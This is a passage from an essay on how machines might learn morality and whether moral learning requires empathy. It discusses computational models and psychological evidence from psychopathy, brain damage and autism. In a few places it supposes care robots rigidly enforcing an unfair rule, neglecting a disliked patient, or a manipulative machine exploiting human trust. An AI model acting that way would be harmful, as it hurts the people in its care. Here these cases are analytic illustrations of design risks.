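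Asking has limits too. Babies and unconscious patients cannot answer, and the daughter may want her mother treated in a way that the mother refuses. Cox accepts that his rule is closer to a guideline, because people often want conflicting things and then have to negotiate. He adds that an action can follow the rule and still be immoral, since the parties to a negotiation can all agree on something that harms someone absent. He also allows that simple rules may be enough for a robot with a simple job, such as making deliveries in a hospital.

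### When reasoning and empathy conflict

If reasoning and empathy still conflict after each has informed the other, reasoning settles the matter in CogPrime. Goertzel and colleagues give the inference component control of the simulator, and an agent at the mature stage uses reason to decide when to be guided by empathy. Empathy can influence what the agent reasons about but has no comparable power to overrule its conclusions, an inequality to which Hume would have objected.

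Putting reasoning in charge protects against partiality, since a robot that vividly simulates one patient can still consider the nine others waiting. It helps less when the principle is bad. Suppose a care home has a rule that residents who refuse a meal lose that evening's visit, and a robot has reasoned that the rule is fair because it applies to everyone. Its simulation shows that one woman is miserable and will be more so without her visitor. A robot that trusts its reasoning will enforce the rule and treat her misery as a feeling to manage. A better carer would take her misery as a sign that something is wrong with the rule.

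The enlightened stage allows that response, because an enlightened agent can revise even its deepest beliefs through experience, reason or empathy. But the list of its features does not specify how much evidence from empathy the agent needs before it reconsiders a principle. If the threshold is too low, any resident who shows enough distress can change the rules for everyone, and if it is too high, the woman loses her visitor every time she can't face dinner.

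## Other models of moral learning used in machines

The upper stages of Goertzel and Bugaj's scheme describe ideals its designers admire, but philosophers disagree about such ideals. In *On How to Build a Moral Machine*, Bello and Bringsjord (2013) see little prospect of agreement. A machine that makes moral judgements about people needs concepts of free will, personhood and responsibility, and philosophers have no widely accepted account of any of these. Bello and Bringsjord also don't expect anyone to build a machine that always does the right thing by some general ethic and can explain itself to the people it works with. They ask builders to start from evidence about how people actually make moral judgements, including the everyday concepts those judgements rely on.

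Many of these judgements depend on cognitive empathy, which psychologists also call mind-reading. For example, people judge a nurse who gives a patient the wrong tablet differently if she misread the label than if she wanted to hurt him. A program that records only the tablet and the harm cannot distinguish these cases. Bello and Bringsjord extended an existing computer model of mind-reading to explore people's intuitions about the self and causal responsibility. Briggs raises a more practical concern in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*. If a robot misperceives or misinterprets a situation, its ethical reasoning relies on false information, so it can act badly even when its principles are sound.

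*Taking Principles Seriously* objected that people's judgements are a biased source for a machine's ethics. Bello and Bringsjord could reply that a robot can use human concepts to understand a complaint without agreeing with it. But the robot would still need a way to decide which human judgements to adopt and which to correct.

### Inferring whose welfare counts

*Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) models how a child could form her own moral values from the choices she sees others make. Her parents rarely tell her how much a cousin should count compared with a stranger, but she sees them lend money to the cousin and walk past the stranger.

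In their model, what a person *i* tries to maximise combines her own welfare with other people's:

U_i = (1 − γ_i) R_i + γ_i Σ_j α_ij R_j

*R* is a person's welfare, γ is how much person *i* cares about others in general, and α_ij is how much she cares about person *j* in particular. The formula is recursive because one person's utility depends on other people's utility. It resembles the payoff formula of Albarracin and colleagues, but it gives each other person a separate weight, so it could represent a ward of patients.

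Nobody could learn a separate weight for every stranger she might meet. The weights therefore come mostly from principles:

α_ij = φ_ij + Σ_p w_i^p f^p(i, j)

A principle here is a kind of relationship that gives one person a reason to help another. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use six: self, kin, in-group, all people, direct reciprocity (between friends who help each other) and indirect reciprocity (within a wider circle of cooperative people). The function *f* is 1 if the relationship holds and 0 otherwise, and *w* is the weight person *i* gives it. The first term, φ, covers feelings about *j* that the principles don't explain, such as love or hatred. If a woman gives kin a weight of 0.5 and all people 0.2, her sister counts for 0.7 and a stranger for 0.2.

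The child sees only choices, so she has to work backwards to the weights. She uses Bayesian inference, which means shifting her belief towards the weights that make those choices more likely. Suppose her mother can do a favour worth 2 to her own brother or one worth 3 to a stranger. The child considers two possibilities:

| If the mother is | Weight on brother | Weight on stranger | Value of helping brother | Value of helping stranger | Chance that she helps her brother |
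|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 88% |
| Impartial | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 27% |

The chances come from the rule Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use for noisy choices, in which the probability of an option is proportional to exp(β × value), with β set to 2 for this illustration. If the child starts undecided and sees her mother help her brother, she should become 77% confident that her mother is partial. A second similar choice would raise that to 91%.

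The inference is hierarchical because the child also estimates what is typical of her mother's group. She assumes that its members' weights cluster around an average, so she learns about the group from each choice she sees. This gives her some idea of what to expect from an uncle she has never met. In a simulated society of 20 people in two groups, a learner who mostly saw her own family and group soon inferred their weights, but remained unsure about the other group's.

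### Two pressures on the learner's own values

A child who knows what her mother values still has to form her own values. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose that two pressures shape them.

Under external alignment, the learner brings her weights closer to those of the people she cares about. She chooses weights that minimise

Σ_i α_Li Σ_p (w_L^p − w_i^p)²

where *L* is the learner. The result is an average in which people she cares about more count for more. Suppose a child gives her mother a weight of 0.9 and a neighbour 0.3. If the mother puts 0.1 on the principle of valuing all people and the neighbour puts 0.5 on it, the child ends up at (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5) / 1.2, or 0.2. If her new values lead her to care about more people, their values enter the average too.

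External alignment can only blend values that a society already has. New ones come from internal alignment, in which the learner makes her principles consistent with how much she actually values each person, feelings included. She minimises

Σ_i [α_Li − Σ_p w_L^p f^p(L, i)]²

For example, a carer looks after two residents from her own village and two outsiders. She gives a weight of 0.6 to her in-group and 0.1 to all people, and divides the rest between herself and her family. She then grows fond of Rosa, one of the outsiders, which adds 0.6 to Rosa's weight.

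| Resident | Weight before | Weight with the new feeling | Weight the revised principles give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each villager | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Rosa | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| The other outsider | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The carer's principles can't tell Rosa from the other outsider, so the best fit gives both of them the average. Her weight on all people rises from 0.1 to 0.4, and her weight on her in-group falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The other outsider now counts four times as much as before, although the carer feels nothing for him. (These figures apply the published formula once and are not results from the paper.)

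This formula specifies how much a feeling should move a principle, which Goertzel and Bugaj's enlightened agent had no way to measure. It has no threshold, so a feeling for one person moves the principle in proportion to that person's share of the people the principle covers. If there had been a hundred outsiders, the carer's fondness for Rosa would have raised the weight the carer gives to all people by only 0.006. This sensibly guards against generalising from a single case, but it would not help the resident who loses her visitor whenever she refuses dinner. One unhappy woman among a hundred would barely change the principle, and a rule can be unfair however few people it hurts. The model could not revise the dinner rule in any case, because its principles determine whose welfare counts, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues leave rules of the form "do not do X" to future work.

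They also admit that people can restore consistency in worse ways. A homophobic father who learns that his child is gay may come to value gay people more, but he may instead make an exception for his child or love the child less.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated how values change across generations that learn from one another, starting with people who cared mostly about family and in-group. When a quarter of each generation became attached to someone chosen at random, impartial principles dominated after three generations. When attachments followed everyday contact, which was mostly within groups, this took about ten generations. When only 5% formed attachments, values changed little in either case. When the researchers switched off internal alignment, the attachments had almost no effect.

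In a simulated society that started out impartial, new attachments within the in-group did not narrow anyone's principles, because those principles already covered the people involved. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call this a "moral ratchet effect". But every new attachment in that simulation was positive. When they gave a single impartial learner a hatred of one person, her principles narrowed. The researchers set all these feelings by hand, so the model shows what could follow from love or hatred, but not why a learner would feel either.

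They suggest that a machine could also start with a broad set of principles and learn from people how much weight to give each one. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) adapts the approach to self-driving cars and evaluates it on answers from the Moral Machine, a website that asks people whom a car should spare in an unavoidable accident. A limited number of answers was enough to usefully describe the values of a person or a group. This supports the inference method, but it does not test whether the two pressures would give a machine good values of its own.

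### Moral sensitivity as a learned skill

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues take the learner's feelings as given, while the philosopher Peter Railton is more interested in how feelings come to carry moral information. His *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020) compares moral learning to learning a language. Infants get few grammar lessons, but they listen for months, form expectations about which sounds come next, and pay more attention when those expectations are wrong. They come to represent the structure of the language because doing so improves their predictions.

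Railton thinks that infants learn to recognise what matters morally in much the same way. Other people are the most important part of an infant's surroundings, and she can predict them better if she keeps track of what they want, know and intend. By nine months, infants can work out a person's goals from her behaviour. In their second year, they help a stranger finish a failed task without being promised a reward. Children of three or four resist an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair, and give that as their reason.

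Such learning needs certain dispositions from the start. An infant must be curious, and she must trust her senses and the people around her before she has any proof that they are reliable. If she waited for proof, she would miss the experiences that could provide it. She can become more selective later. Railton thinks a readiness to cooperate works the same way, because someone has to make the first move.

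In his account, the brain uses affect to combine many pieces of information and evaluation into a single response, which then redirects attention, memory, reasoning and readiness to act. For example, a nurse hears a patient say "I'm fine" a little too quickly. She feels uneasy before she knows why, and checks the chart. Her unease is a judgement that something is wrong, and experience can make it more accurate. If she often finds nothing on the chart, she should learn to worry less about replies like that.

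Railton argues that an artificial system could acquire this sensitivity without human feelings. He points to programs that learned to translate by finding patterns in large bodies of text, without anyone programming in the grammar. Such a program could choose "Where are the snows of yesteryear?" over a flatter translation of the French line without feeling nostalgic. A machine could likewise infer people's inner states from their behaviour and give their goals weight for their own sake, without sharing their experience. It might begin by watching people for countless hours and predicting what happens in the next second, then the next minute, and go on to work alongside them. Railton says he has no expertise in building such a machine, and he reports no experiment with one.

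He doubts that programming principles into a machine would work, because philosophers still disagree about the fundamental ones and because, as Kant also argued, applying any principle takes judgement. More specific rules could only be rules of thumb, since situations vary too much. But a learned sensitivity is harder to inspect than the clauses of MedEthEx.

Prediction alone also gives a machine only cognitive empathy, which con men have too. Railton replies that moral sensitivity and general intelligence grow from the same abilities, so removing one would damage the other. He cites research in which psychopaths had trouble with attention, self-control and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves. He accepts that manipulative people can be clever and successful, but argues that they exploit communities of trust that they could not build. Even if he is right, a manipulative machine could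 exploit the communities people have already built. Learning to predict would not make a machine give weight to other people's goals for their own sake. Its builders would have to make the moral decision to design it that way.

### Judging acts by the character behind them

Railton supports his account of adults with informal polls of his students, which he calls only suggestive. About 80% would divert a runaway trolley from five workers onto a track where it kills one. About 75% would not push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley with his body. Some psychologists attribute the difference to an automatic aversion to using physical force on someone, so Railton also used cases without such force. In one, you could save the five by beckoning to a man so that he steps in front of the trolley, and 60% to 70% of students still said no. But 70% to 90% would wave the five workers off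 the track, even though another man would see the same wave and step into the trolley's path.

Railton then asked the students how each act would affect their trust in a roommate who had done it. Most would trust the roommate less for pushing or beckoning, but diverting the trolley or waving usually made no difference. His explanation is that people judge an act partly by imagining what kind of person would do it. If he is right, a machine trained only on verdicts about acts would miss some of what people are judging.

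Virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle, also starts from character, and some researchers want to build artificial virtuous agents. Jakob Stenseke, one of these researchers, wrote a doctoral thesis on ethics "from theory to machine implementation" called *How to build nice robots* (2025). In simulations he published in 2022, agents faced a tragedy of the commons, in which each does better by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. The agents' virtues were dispositions that they adjusted through experience, and they learned to deal with the cooperation problem. Stenseke set the overall reward, which represented Aristotle's idea of flourishing, so the agents were learning how to achieve a goal he had defined.

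### One decision in LIDA

These accounts explain how values might form, but an agent also has to combine its values and feelings when it acts. Wallach and Allen, who set out the top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches, worked on this with the computer scientist Stan Franklin in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* (2010). They use LIDA, a general model of human thinking developed by Franklin's group. LIDA follows the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, in which many specialised processes work in parallel and compete for attention. The winner's information goes to all the others, and Baars takes that information to be what the person is conscious of.

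LIDA repeats a short cycle of perceiving, attending and acting, which happens five to ten times a second in humans. Wallach and colleagues use the example of an employee who uses Photoshop, an expensive program, at work and wants to copy it onto her home computer.

1. She perceives the program, which activates items in her perceptual memory. Some of these items are feelings, each of them either positive or negative, with a strength that varies from moment to moment. They become attached to whatever she perceives at the time.
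2. Her perceptions call up memories, which carry feelings of their own. She might remember enjoying the program, for example.
3. Small processes called attention codelets pick out parts of the situation and compete to bring them to her attention. Strong feelings help a codelet win. One wins with the idea "Let's copy it."
4. If she had often copied software legitimately, she might simply do it again. The situation is new to her, so the proposal starts a deliberation, and a timer begins to run. If nothing interrupts the timer, she will copy the program.
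5. She associates copying with stealing, so the proposal calls up the rule "thou shalt not steal" from her memory for facts. Another codelet uses it to raise an objection, which stops the timer.
6. A third codelet replies that she would mostly use the program for work, and the timer starts again.

The argument could go on forever, so Wallach and colleagues weaken each codelet every time it succeeds and shorten the timer every time it restarts. The employee acts on a proposal if the timer runs out before anything opposes it.

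A rule first used in an argument can also come to work like a feeling of reluctance. If the employee often applies the rule to software, LIDA may form a new perceptual item, "don't copy software without a licence", linked to negative feelings. When she next sees a program she wants, this item is part of what she perceives, and it stops the proposal to copy it from arising.

In LIDA, unlike CogPrime, reasoning does not control the decision. A rule influences the decision only when it wins attention, so a sound objection can lose because it is too weak to win attention, because it has weakened with repetition, or because time runs out. Wallach and colleagues accept that moral decisions are messy and that a deadline may force one before the objections are settled. This is realistic about people but worrying in a machine that looks after patients. For example, a nurse's objection to hiding a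 tablet in a patient's jam should not count for less the third time she raises it.

LIDA also learns by comparing an action's expected result with its actual result. An employee who expected to get away with copying the program, and did, would presumably become more likely to do it again. Wallach and colleagues say that LIDA is "morally neutral" and could act on strong impulses without considering anyone else's needs. It also could not represent other people's beliefs and intentions, an ability that Bello and Bringsjord place near the start of moral development.

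### Feeling as input, teacher or motive

| Account | What the agent learns, and from what | Where principles enter | What feeling does | What researchers had run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bello and Bringsjord | Everyday moral concepts, which builders take from evidence about human judgement | As folk concepts that constrain the design | An input, when the agent reads it in others | A model of mind-reading, on intuitions about the self and causal responsibility |
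| Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues | How much each relationship counts, from other people's choices and its own attachments | As relationships whose weights it adjusts | A teacher that revises principles, and a motive for helping particular people | Simulated societies of 20, and a related model on car dilemmas |
| Railton | Models of people and situations, from failed predictions and shared work | As rules of thumb | An input that evaluates the situation, and a motive | No system |
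| Wallach and colleagues | Links between situations, feelings and actions, from whatever wins its attention | As objections or support during deliberation | The only source of motivation, which also affects how much it learns | Parts of LIDA, and an earlier program that found new posts for US sailors, but no moral decision |

Homeostatic coupling used another agent's need as a motive, and its designers fixed the strength of that motive in advance. The accounts in the table give feeling a larger role, which creates more ways for it to go wrong. Suppose a robot comes to dislike a patient who shouts at it. If the dislike is only an input, the robot can weigh it against the patient's chart and discount it. If it is a motive, the robot may neglect the patient for as long as the dislike lasts. If it is a teacher, the robot may revise its principles to fit the dislike, and give less weight to patients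 who have never shouted at anyone.

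## Does learning morality require empathy?

Empathy could matter for acquiring moral competence or for exercising it. A child may need empathy to learn morality but be able to manage without it later, just as someone who learned to talk by listening can usually go on talking if she loses her hearing at forty. Or people may need empathy every time they exercise moral competence, however much they have learned. Evidence about one of these claims may have no bearing on the other.

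A nurse at the end of a double shift may feel nothing for a patient who refuses her tablet and still treat the patient well. This suggests that people can act morally without feeling empathy at the time. It shows little about whether they need empathy to learn morality, because the nurse had felt for people for years before that night. To test that, researchers need people who lacked empathy while they were growing up. Nobody can ethically raise a child that way, so researchers have turned to psychopathy, early brain damage and autism, though none of these conditions affects empathy alone.

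If empathy is required only for learning morality, a machine might be able to adopt what empathic people have already learned. If every moral decision requires it, the machine needs empathy, or something that serves the same function, for as long as it runs.

### Psychopathy and the moral/conventional task

Psychopathy is a pattern of traits that includes superficial charm, dishonesty, poor impulse control and a lack of guilt and empathy. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose 1941 book shaped the modern diagnosis, compared it to colour blindness. He wrote that one patient could repeat the words for moral values but had no way to realise that he did not understand them.

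In 1995 the psychologist R. J. R. Blair tested this idea by asking offenders, as Turiel's group had asked children, whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. Psychopathic offenders were worse than other offenders at distinguishing moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Blair's explanation in *Neurobiological basis of psychopathy* is that the victim's distress acts as a punishment. When a child hits someone and the victim cries, the child finds the crying unpleasant. After enough of these episodes, the thought of hitting becomes unpleasant too. A child who is indifferent to crying never gets this punishment, and can learn that hitting is worse than talking out of turn only by being told so by adults.

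Blair's account of how affective empathy could teach morality is clear, but the experiment behind it is weak. The philosopher David Sackris points out in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment* that Blair's psychopathic group consisted of ten white men in a treatment facility, and that only six of them failed to distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Those six also erred in the opposite direction from the one Blair expected, treating breaches of convention as moral wrongs that no authority could make acceptable. Blair suggested that the men were trying to look reformed. If so, their answers may reflect what they wanted the staff to hear rather than what they thought.

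In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) tried to remove the incentive for offenders to look good by condemning everything. They gave 109 offenders a list of transgressions, told them that half were wrong regardless of the rules, and asked them to sort the list accordingly. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the offenders sorted the list, but IQ and some of the narrower traits within psychopathy did. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

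Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, objects that the new method changed the question. Blair had asked offenders what they themselves thought, while Aharoni and colleagues in effect asked offenders to predict what most people think, which an anthropologist can do for a society whose morality she rejects. It also helped the offenders to be told that exactly half the items belonged in each group. Levy reports that intelligence explained 54% of the variance in their answers, which makes sense if the task rewards spotting patterns in how others use moral words. The emotional side of psychopathy did predict worse performance. He concludes that psychopathic people may know the rules without believing they are bound by them.

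Sackris and Levy even disagree about whether anyone has replicated Blair's result. Sackris writes that every attempt failed, while Levy finds partial support. In one of the disputed studies, Mairead Dolan and Rachael Fullam found that young offenders high in psychopathy could tell moral from conventional transgressions, but did not reliably use independence from authority to do so. Whether that counts as a failure to replicate depends on how the distinction is defined, and Levy doubts that the task's criteria belong together. For example, pinching someone hurts them but is less serious than blocking a motorway entrance at rush hour, and boxers hurt each other with permission.

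Other tests of moral judgement point to a small difference. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. The studies used either sacrificial dilemmas, such as whether to kill one person to save five, or measures of moral reasoning based on Kohlberg's stages. A positive correlation means that people with more psychopathic traits gave more unusual answers.

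| Studies included | Samples | Correlation with psychopathy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27 | 0.14 |
| Sacrificial dilemmas | 17 | 0.16 |
| Kohlbergian reasoning | 11 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Published | 20 | 0.18 |
| Unpublished | 7 | 0.03 (not significant) |

A correlation of 0.14 means that psychopathy accounts for about 2% of the variation in answers. Even this may overstate the deficit, because Marshall and colleagues counted willingness to sacrifice one person to save five as the unusual answer, and a utilitarian would give that answer on principle.

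Larger differences may appear when researchers ask people about their own standards or conduct. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 102 students considered ten moral dilemmas. Students with more psychopathic traits were no more likely to call the harmful act acceptable, but were more likely to say they would do it. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of dilemma research, describes a study that asked some participants what they found acceptable and others what society would find acceptable. The results suggested that psychopathy affects people's own standards and their understanding of society's standards. So the offenders who sorted the list correctly may have known most of what their society condemns while caring less about it.

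These studies also rely on the assumption that psychopathic people lack empathy. *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior and empathy*, a meta-analysis of 477 records covering 142,692 people, found that groups high in psychopathy scored 0.40 standard deviations lower on affective empathy and 0.22 lower on cognitive empathy. If scores follow a bell curve, about a third of the high-psychopathy groups would show more affective empathy than the average person in the comparison groups. In a 2025 review, presented in Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster*, Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues asked whether psychopathic people lack empathy at all. Studies of people with somewhat reduced empathy and almost normal moral judgement are poor evidence about how a child with no empathy would develop.

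Younger people might reveal more, since they are still learning. *Do juvenile offenders have different morals*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, reports that juvenile offenders with psychopathic traits show a wider range of abnormalities in moral reasoning than adults do. They may later learn moral reasoning in some other way, or they may only learn to give acceptable answers. However, in the two adolescent samples that Marshall and colleagues found, more psychopathic teenagers gave more typical answers.

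### Brain damage in childhood and adulthood

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, helps people connect situations with emotional reactions. Children often recover from brain injuries better than adults do, but this region seems to be an exception. According to *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability*, two studies found that damage earlier in life led to milder cognitive problems but worse social and moral reasoning.

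In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults, aged 20 and 23, with prefrontal cortex damage from early childhood. Their general intelligence was largely intact, but they lacked empathy, behaved amorally and reasoned about moral dilemmas at Kohlberg's pre-conventional level. People who suffer damage to the same region in adulthood often behave irresponsibly too, but some can still reason well about moral problems. A patient known as EVR did so when researchers gave him Kohlberg's dilemmas.

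Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues compared early and late damage more directly in 2014. Patients with early damage were more likely than the comparison participants to approve of self-interested acts that broke a moral rule, but patients whose damage occurred in adulthood were not.

*Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* suggests why B.W., a boy born with the malformation, might differ in moral judgement from two people who had similar damage as adults. The region may help people acquire moral knowledge as well as apply it, and adults may be able to keep using what they learned before the injury. If the region only helped people apply that knowledge, damage at any age should have much the same effect on their judgement. Sackris mentions a more striking adult case, in which damage destroyed the whole limbic system, a set of structures closely involved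 in emotion, without changing the patient's conception of morality.

This is the best human evidence that learning morality and exercising moral judgement have different requirements, but it comes from very few people. Anderson and colleagues studied two patients, and the group in the 2014 study was also small because such early and localised injuries are rare. A few unusual upbringings could have affected the results.

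The damage also affects much more than empathy. *The neurobiology of moral sense* links early damage to insensitivity to future consequences and to bad behaviour that repeated attempts fail to correct. The patient in *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality* became very impulsive. A boy who ignores the consequences of his actions will learn little from seeing his sister cry or from being sent to his room. Early damage may also disturb the growth of other brain areas that depend on this one, so an adult with early damage may lack more than what he failed to learn as a child.

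### Kennett's argument from autism

Psychopathic people are usually thought to lack both empathy and moral concern. In 2002 the philosopher Jeanette Kennett argued that autism shows a person can have moral concern while lacking empathy. Many autistic people find it hard to tell what others are thinking or feeling, but care a great deal about treating people fairly. Kennett drew on autobiographical accounts, including Temple Grandin's, by people who used observation and logic to work out how to treat others. In her view, their concern rests on something close to what Kant described, the capacity to be moved by recognizing that something is a reason to act.

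This also gave her a different account of psychopathy. A psychopathic man often disregards his own future as readily as he disregards other people, so his failing may be in practical reason. Levy gives this some support, arguing that psychopathic people have trouble with mental time travel, the ability to imagine their own past and future, and therefore do not fully understand what it is to be a person.

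Critics reply that autism mainly affects cognitive empathy. Blair found in the 1990s that autistic children could separate moral from conventional wrongs even when they failed tests of understanding other people's beliefs, and that pictures of distressed people produced a bodily response in them. In 2008 Isabel Dziobek and colleagues compared 17 adults with Asperger syndrome, then a separate diagnosis, with 18 other adults. Those with Asperger syndrome were worse at identifying what people in photographs felt, but reported as much emotional concern for them. An autistic boy may not know why a classmate is crying and still find the crying hard to bear, and Blair's account of moral learning requires only that the crying distress him.

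Kennett's argument therefore succeeds against the claim that moral concern requires a quick, intuitive grasp of other minds, but not against the claim that it requires affective empathy, because most of the autistic people in her examples may have had that. Some autistic people, however, show weaker affective empathy. In 2010, Geoffrey Bird and colleagues measured brain responses to another person's pain and found that weaker responses were associated with alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own feelings, and not with autism itself. People with severe alexithymia who had been conscientious since childhood would test Kennett's claim better than autistic people in general.

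The size of the cognitive difference is also in doubt. The sociologist Damian Milton argues that the misunderstanding is mutual, since non-autistic people often misread autistic people. A test that uses only non-autistic faces and conversations would count this mismatch as a deficit in the autistic person.

The philosopher Victoria McGeer also questioned Kennett's explanation, suggesting that autistic people's moral concern might come partly from a strong desire for order. If she is right, a feeling still motivates them, but it is not a response to anybody's distress. A care robot built on that model might keep its promises to a patient because it treats a broken promise as a kind of disorder. It would have to learn separately that the patient minds when a promise is broken.

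### How an explanation gives a principle its force

A child who hurts someone feels something about it but does not yet have a moral principle. The psychologist Martin Hoffman tried to explain how such feelings become connected to principles. His account centres on inductive discipline, the practice of explaining to a child how an act affected its victim.

If a boy pushes his sister off a swing, his father could smack him or turn away coldly until the boy apologises. Or he could use induction and say something like, "Look, she's crying. You pushed her, and now her knee is bleeding." According to Hoffman, induction works in several steps.

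1. The father's disapproval puts some pressure on the boy, so he listens. With too little pressure he would carry on playing, and with too much he would worry only about himself.
2. The explanation directs his attention to his sister's pain, and affective empathy makes him feel some of it.
3. The explanation also identifies him as the cause, which turns his distress into guilt.
4. He remembers the act, her pain and his guilt together. After many such episodes, the thought of pushing someone brings back enough guilt to stop him.
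5. He gradually forgets who told him that pushing hurts people but remembers the idea itself, so it comes to feel like his own.

When the boy later hears a general principle such as "don't hurt people to get your own way", he connects it to these memories, and it takes on some of their emotional force. The principle also covers harms he has never caused or seen. The link to his memories answers the objection that an agent can know a rule without being moved by it. He needs empathy to care about his sister's hurt knee, and he needs the explanation because he might otherwise find her crying unpleasant and simply leave the garden.

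*Themes and Theories Revisited* reports early studies in which children whose parents reasoned with them were more helpful, while children whose parents used commands and physical force were more aggressive and domineering. In 1996 Julia Krevans and John Gibbs tested the link Hoffman proposed. According to *The Associations between Perceived Parenting Styles, Empathy, and Altruistic Choices*, they found that children with inductive parents, who reason with their children, were more empathic, and that more empathic children were more prosocial (more inclined to help, share and comfort). They also found that empathy accounted for the connection between parents' discipline and children's prosocial behaviour.

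A 1979 study by Carolyn Zahn-Waxler and colleagues suggests that the parent's own feeling matters too. Toddlers were more likely to make amends when their mothers explained the harm with strong emotion. The mothers whose explanations worked were often forceful rather than patient.

None of this establishes that empathy causes the learning. Parents who explain things may also be warmer, and *Developing kind emotions in caring environments*, a 2026 review, describes how warm and responsive care helps children regulate their emotions. These parents may also pass on genes that make their children more empathic. Considerate children may also lead their parents to explain more, since they are easier to reason with.

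Following the same children over time only partly helps to answer this question. *Prosocial Behavior in Adolescence* (Van der Graaff, Carlo and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 497 adolescents six times about their empathic concern, their perspective taking and how often they helped others. *Longitudinal associations between parent–child attachment and prosocial behaviour* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 557 Chinese students three times, notes that researchers rarely separate lasting differences between people from changes within one person. Kind teenagers may score high on both empathy and helping every year, even if a rise in one never leads to a rise in the other. Hoffman's account requires that when a person's empathy rises, their helping rises as a result. Both studies also relied on self-reports, and teenagers who like to think of themselves as kind may overstate both their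 empathy and their helpfulness.

In *Testing Causal Effects of Empathy on Children's Prosociality in Politeness Dilemmas*, Thiede, Stengelin and colleagues (2023) gave some of 96 German children aged five to eight an exercise designed to increase their empathy. The children then gave an artist their opinion of a drawing, which let them cheer the artist up or tell a polite lie. The exercise raised empathy compared with the control group but did not change how the children treated the artist. However, a single exercise cannot reproduce years of discipline, and calling a bad drawing good is a strange test of moral growth, because a child who has learned both kindness and honesty might hesitate to do it.

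### Prinz's case against necessity

The philosopher Jesse Prinz agrees with Hume that morality depends on feeling, but denies that the feeling has to be empathy. In a 2011 essay he considered separately whether people need empathy to make moral judgements, to develop morally and to act well.

Prinz argues that people can make moral judgements without empathy. They condemn tax evasion, which has no obvious victim, without imagining a particular taxpayer's distress. Someone whose bicycle is stolen can also judge the theft wrong without empathising with herself. Prinz thinks the judgement in such cases rests on emotions such as anger, guilt or disgust.

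Prinz argued that moral development does not require empathy, because parents have other ways to make a child feel bad about an act. They can punish him or withdraw affection, and he can copy the anger they show when someone cheats. Psychopathic people might fail to learn from any of this because all their emotions are shallow. Their lack of empathy would then be one symptom among several, not the cause of their moral failings. Prinz also argued that empathy only weakly motivates moral conduct. Angry people will accept a real loss to punish a cheat, while fellow feeling often fades when helping requires a large sacrifice.

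Some evidence counts against the claim about shallow emotion. In 1997 Blair and colleagues showed pictures to 18 psychopathic men convicted of murder or manslaughter and measured changes in their skin conductance. The men responded less than other offenders to crying faces, but just as much to threatening pictures such as a snake or a shark's mouth. Sackris argues more generally that if feelings guide everyday choices, as some psychologists believe, people with shallow feelings should also have trouble deciding what to eat or wear. But he uses this point to doubt that psychopathic people have any specifically moral deficit, and that doubt would not support the view that empathy is necessary either.

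Turiel's findings are a harder problem for Prinz. Adults disapprove of both hitting and wearing pyjamas to school, yet young children tell the two kinds of wrong apart. Blair can explain this by saying that only hitting makes someone cry. Prinz can answer that adults are angrier about hitting and give different reasons for forbidding it, so children have other clues. To test these explanations, researchers would need to know how children classify a harmful act that they have never seen adults react to. If children recognise it as wrong on their own, they are probably learning something from the victim's distress that they don't learn from adults' reactions.

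Jean Decety and Jason Cowell, who study empathy in the brain and in child development, argued in 2014 that there is no single answer to whether morality requires empathy. In their account, "empathy" covers emotional sharing, empathic concern and perspective taking, and each relates to morality differently. Empathic concern motivates people to care for those in need. Perspective taking can help people understand strangers, but it does not ensure that they will treat them well. Emotional sharing, or affective empathy, is usually stronger for people who are close or similar, so it can work against fairness. Decety and Cowell therefore consider empathy important to moral life, but not the source of all morality.

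Prinz's examples fit this division fairly well. They show that a person can condemn tax evasion without sharing anyone's distress, but not that she could have learned to care about other people if she had never felt concern for anyone.

### From children to machines

The evidence is strongest against the claim that every moral judgement requires affective empathy. Some adults with severe damage to the emotional systems of the brain still make sound moral judgements, and so do many psychopathic offenders. Acting on a judgement seems to depend more on feeling, though that feeling could be guilt or a desire for order rather than empathy. Affective empathy normally seems to help people learn morality, but no one has shown that they can't learn it without empathy. There is also no known case of a person who clearly lacked affective empathy from birth and still became morally competent.

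These conclusions do not transfer directly to machines. In Blair's account, the victim's distress matters because it acts as a punishment for the child, but a programmer can penalize a machine directly, as Bussmann and colleagues did to protect the cat. Responding to distress may still help a machine with harms that its designers have not thought of.

People who lack empathy also have other motives that a machine may lack. A boy who is unmoved by his sister's tears still wants his father's approval and dislikes being sent to his room, so his parents can appeal to those motives while he learns. Prinz's alternatives to empathy are guilt, anger and the fear of losing affection, and a robot without empathy may have none of these either. His argument is therefore less reassuring than it might seem to builders who start from principles.

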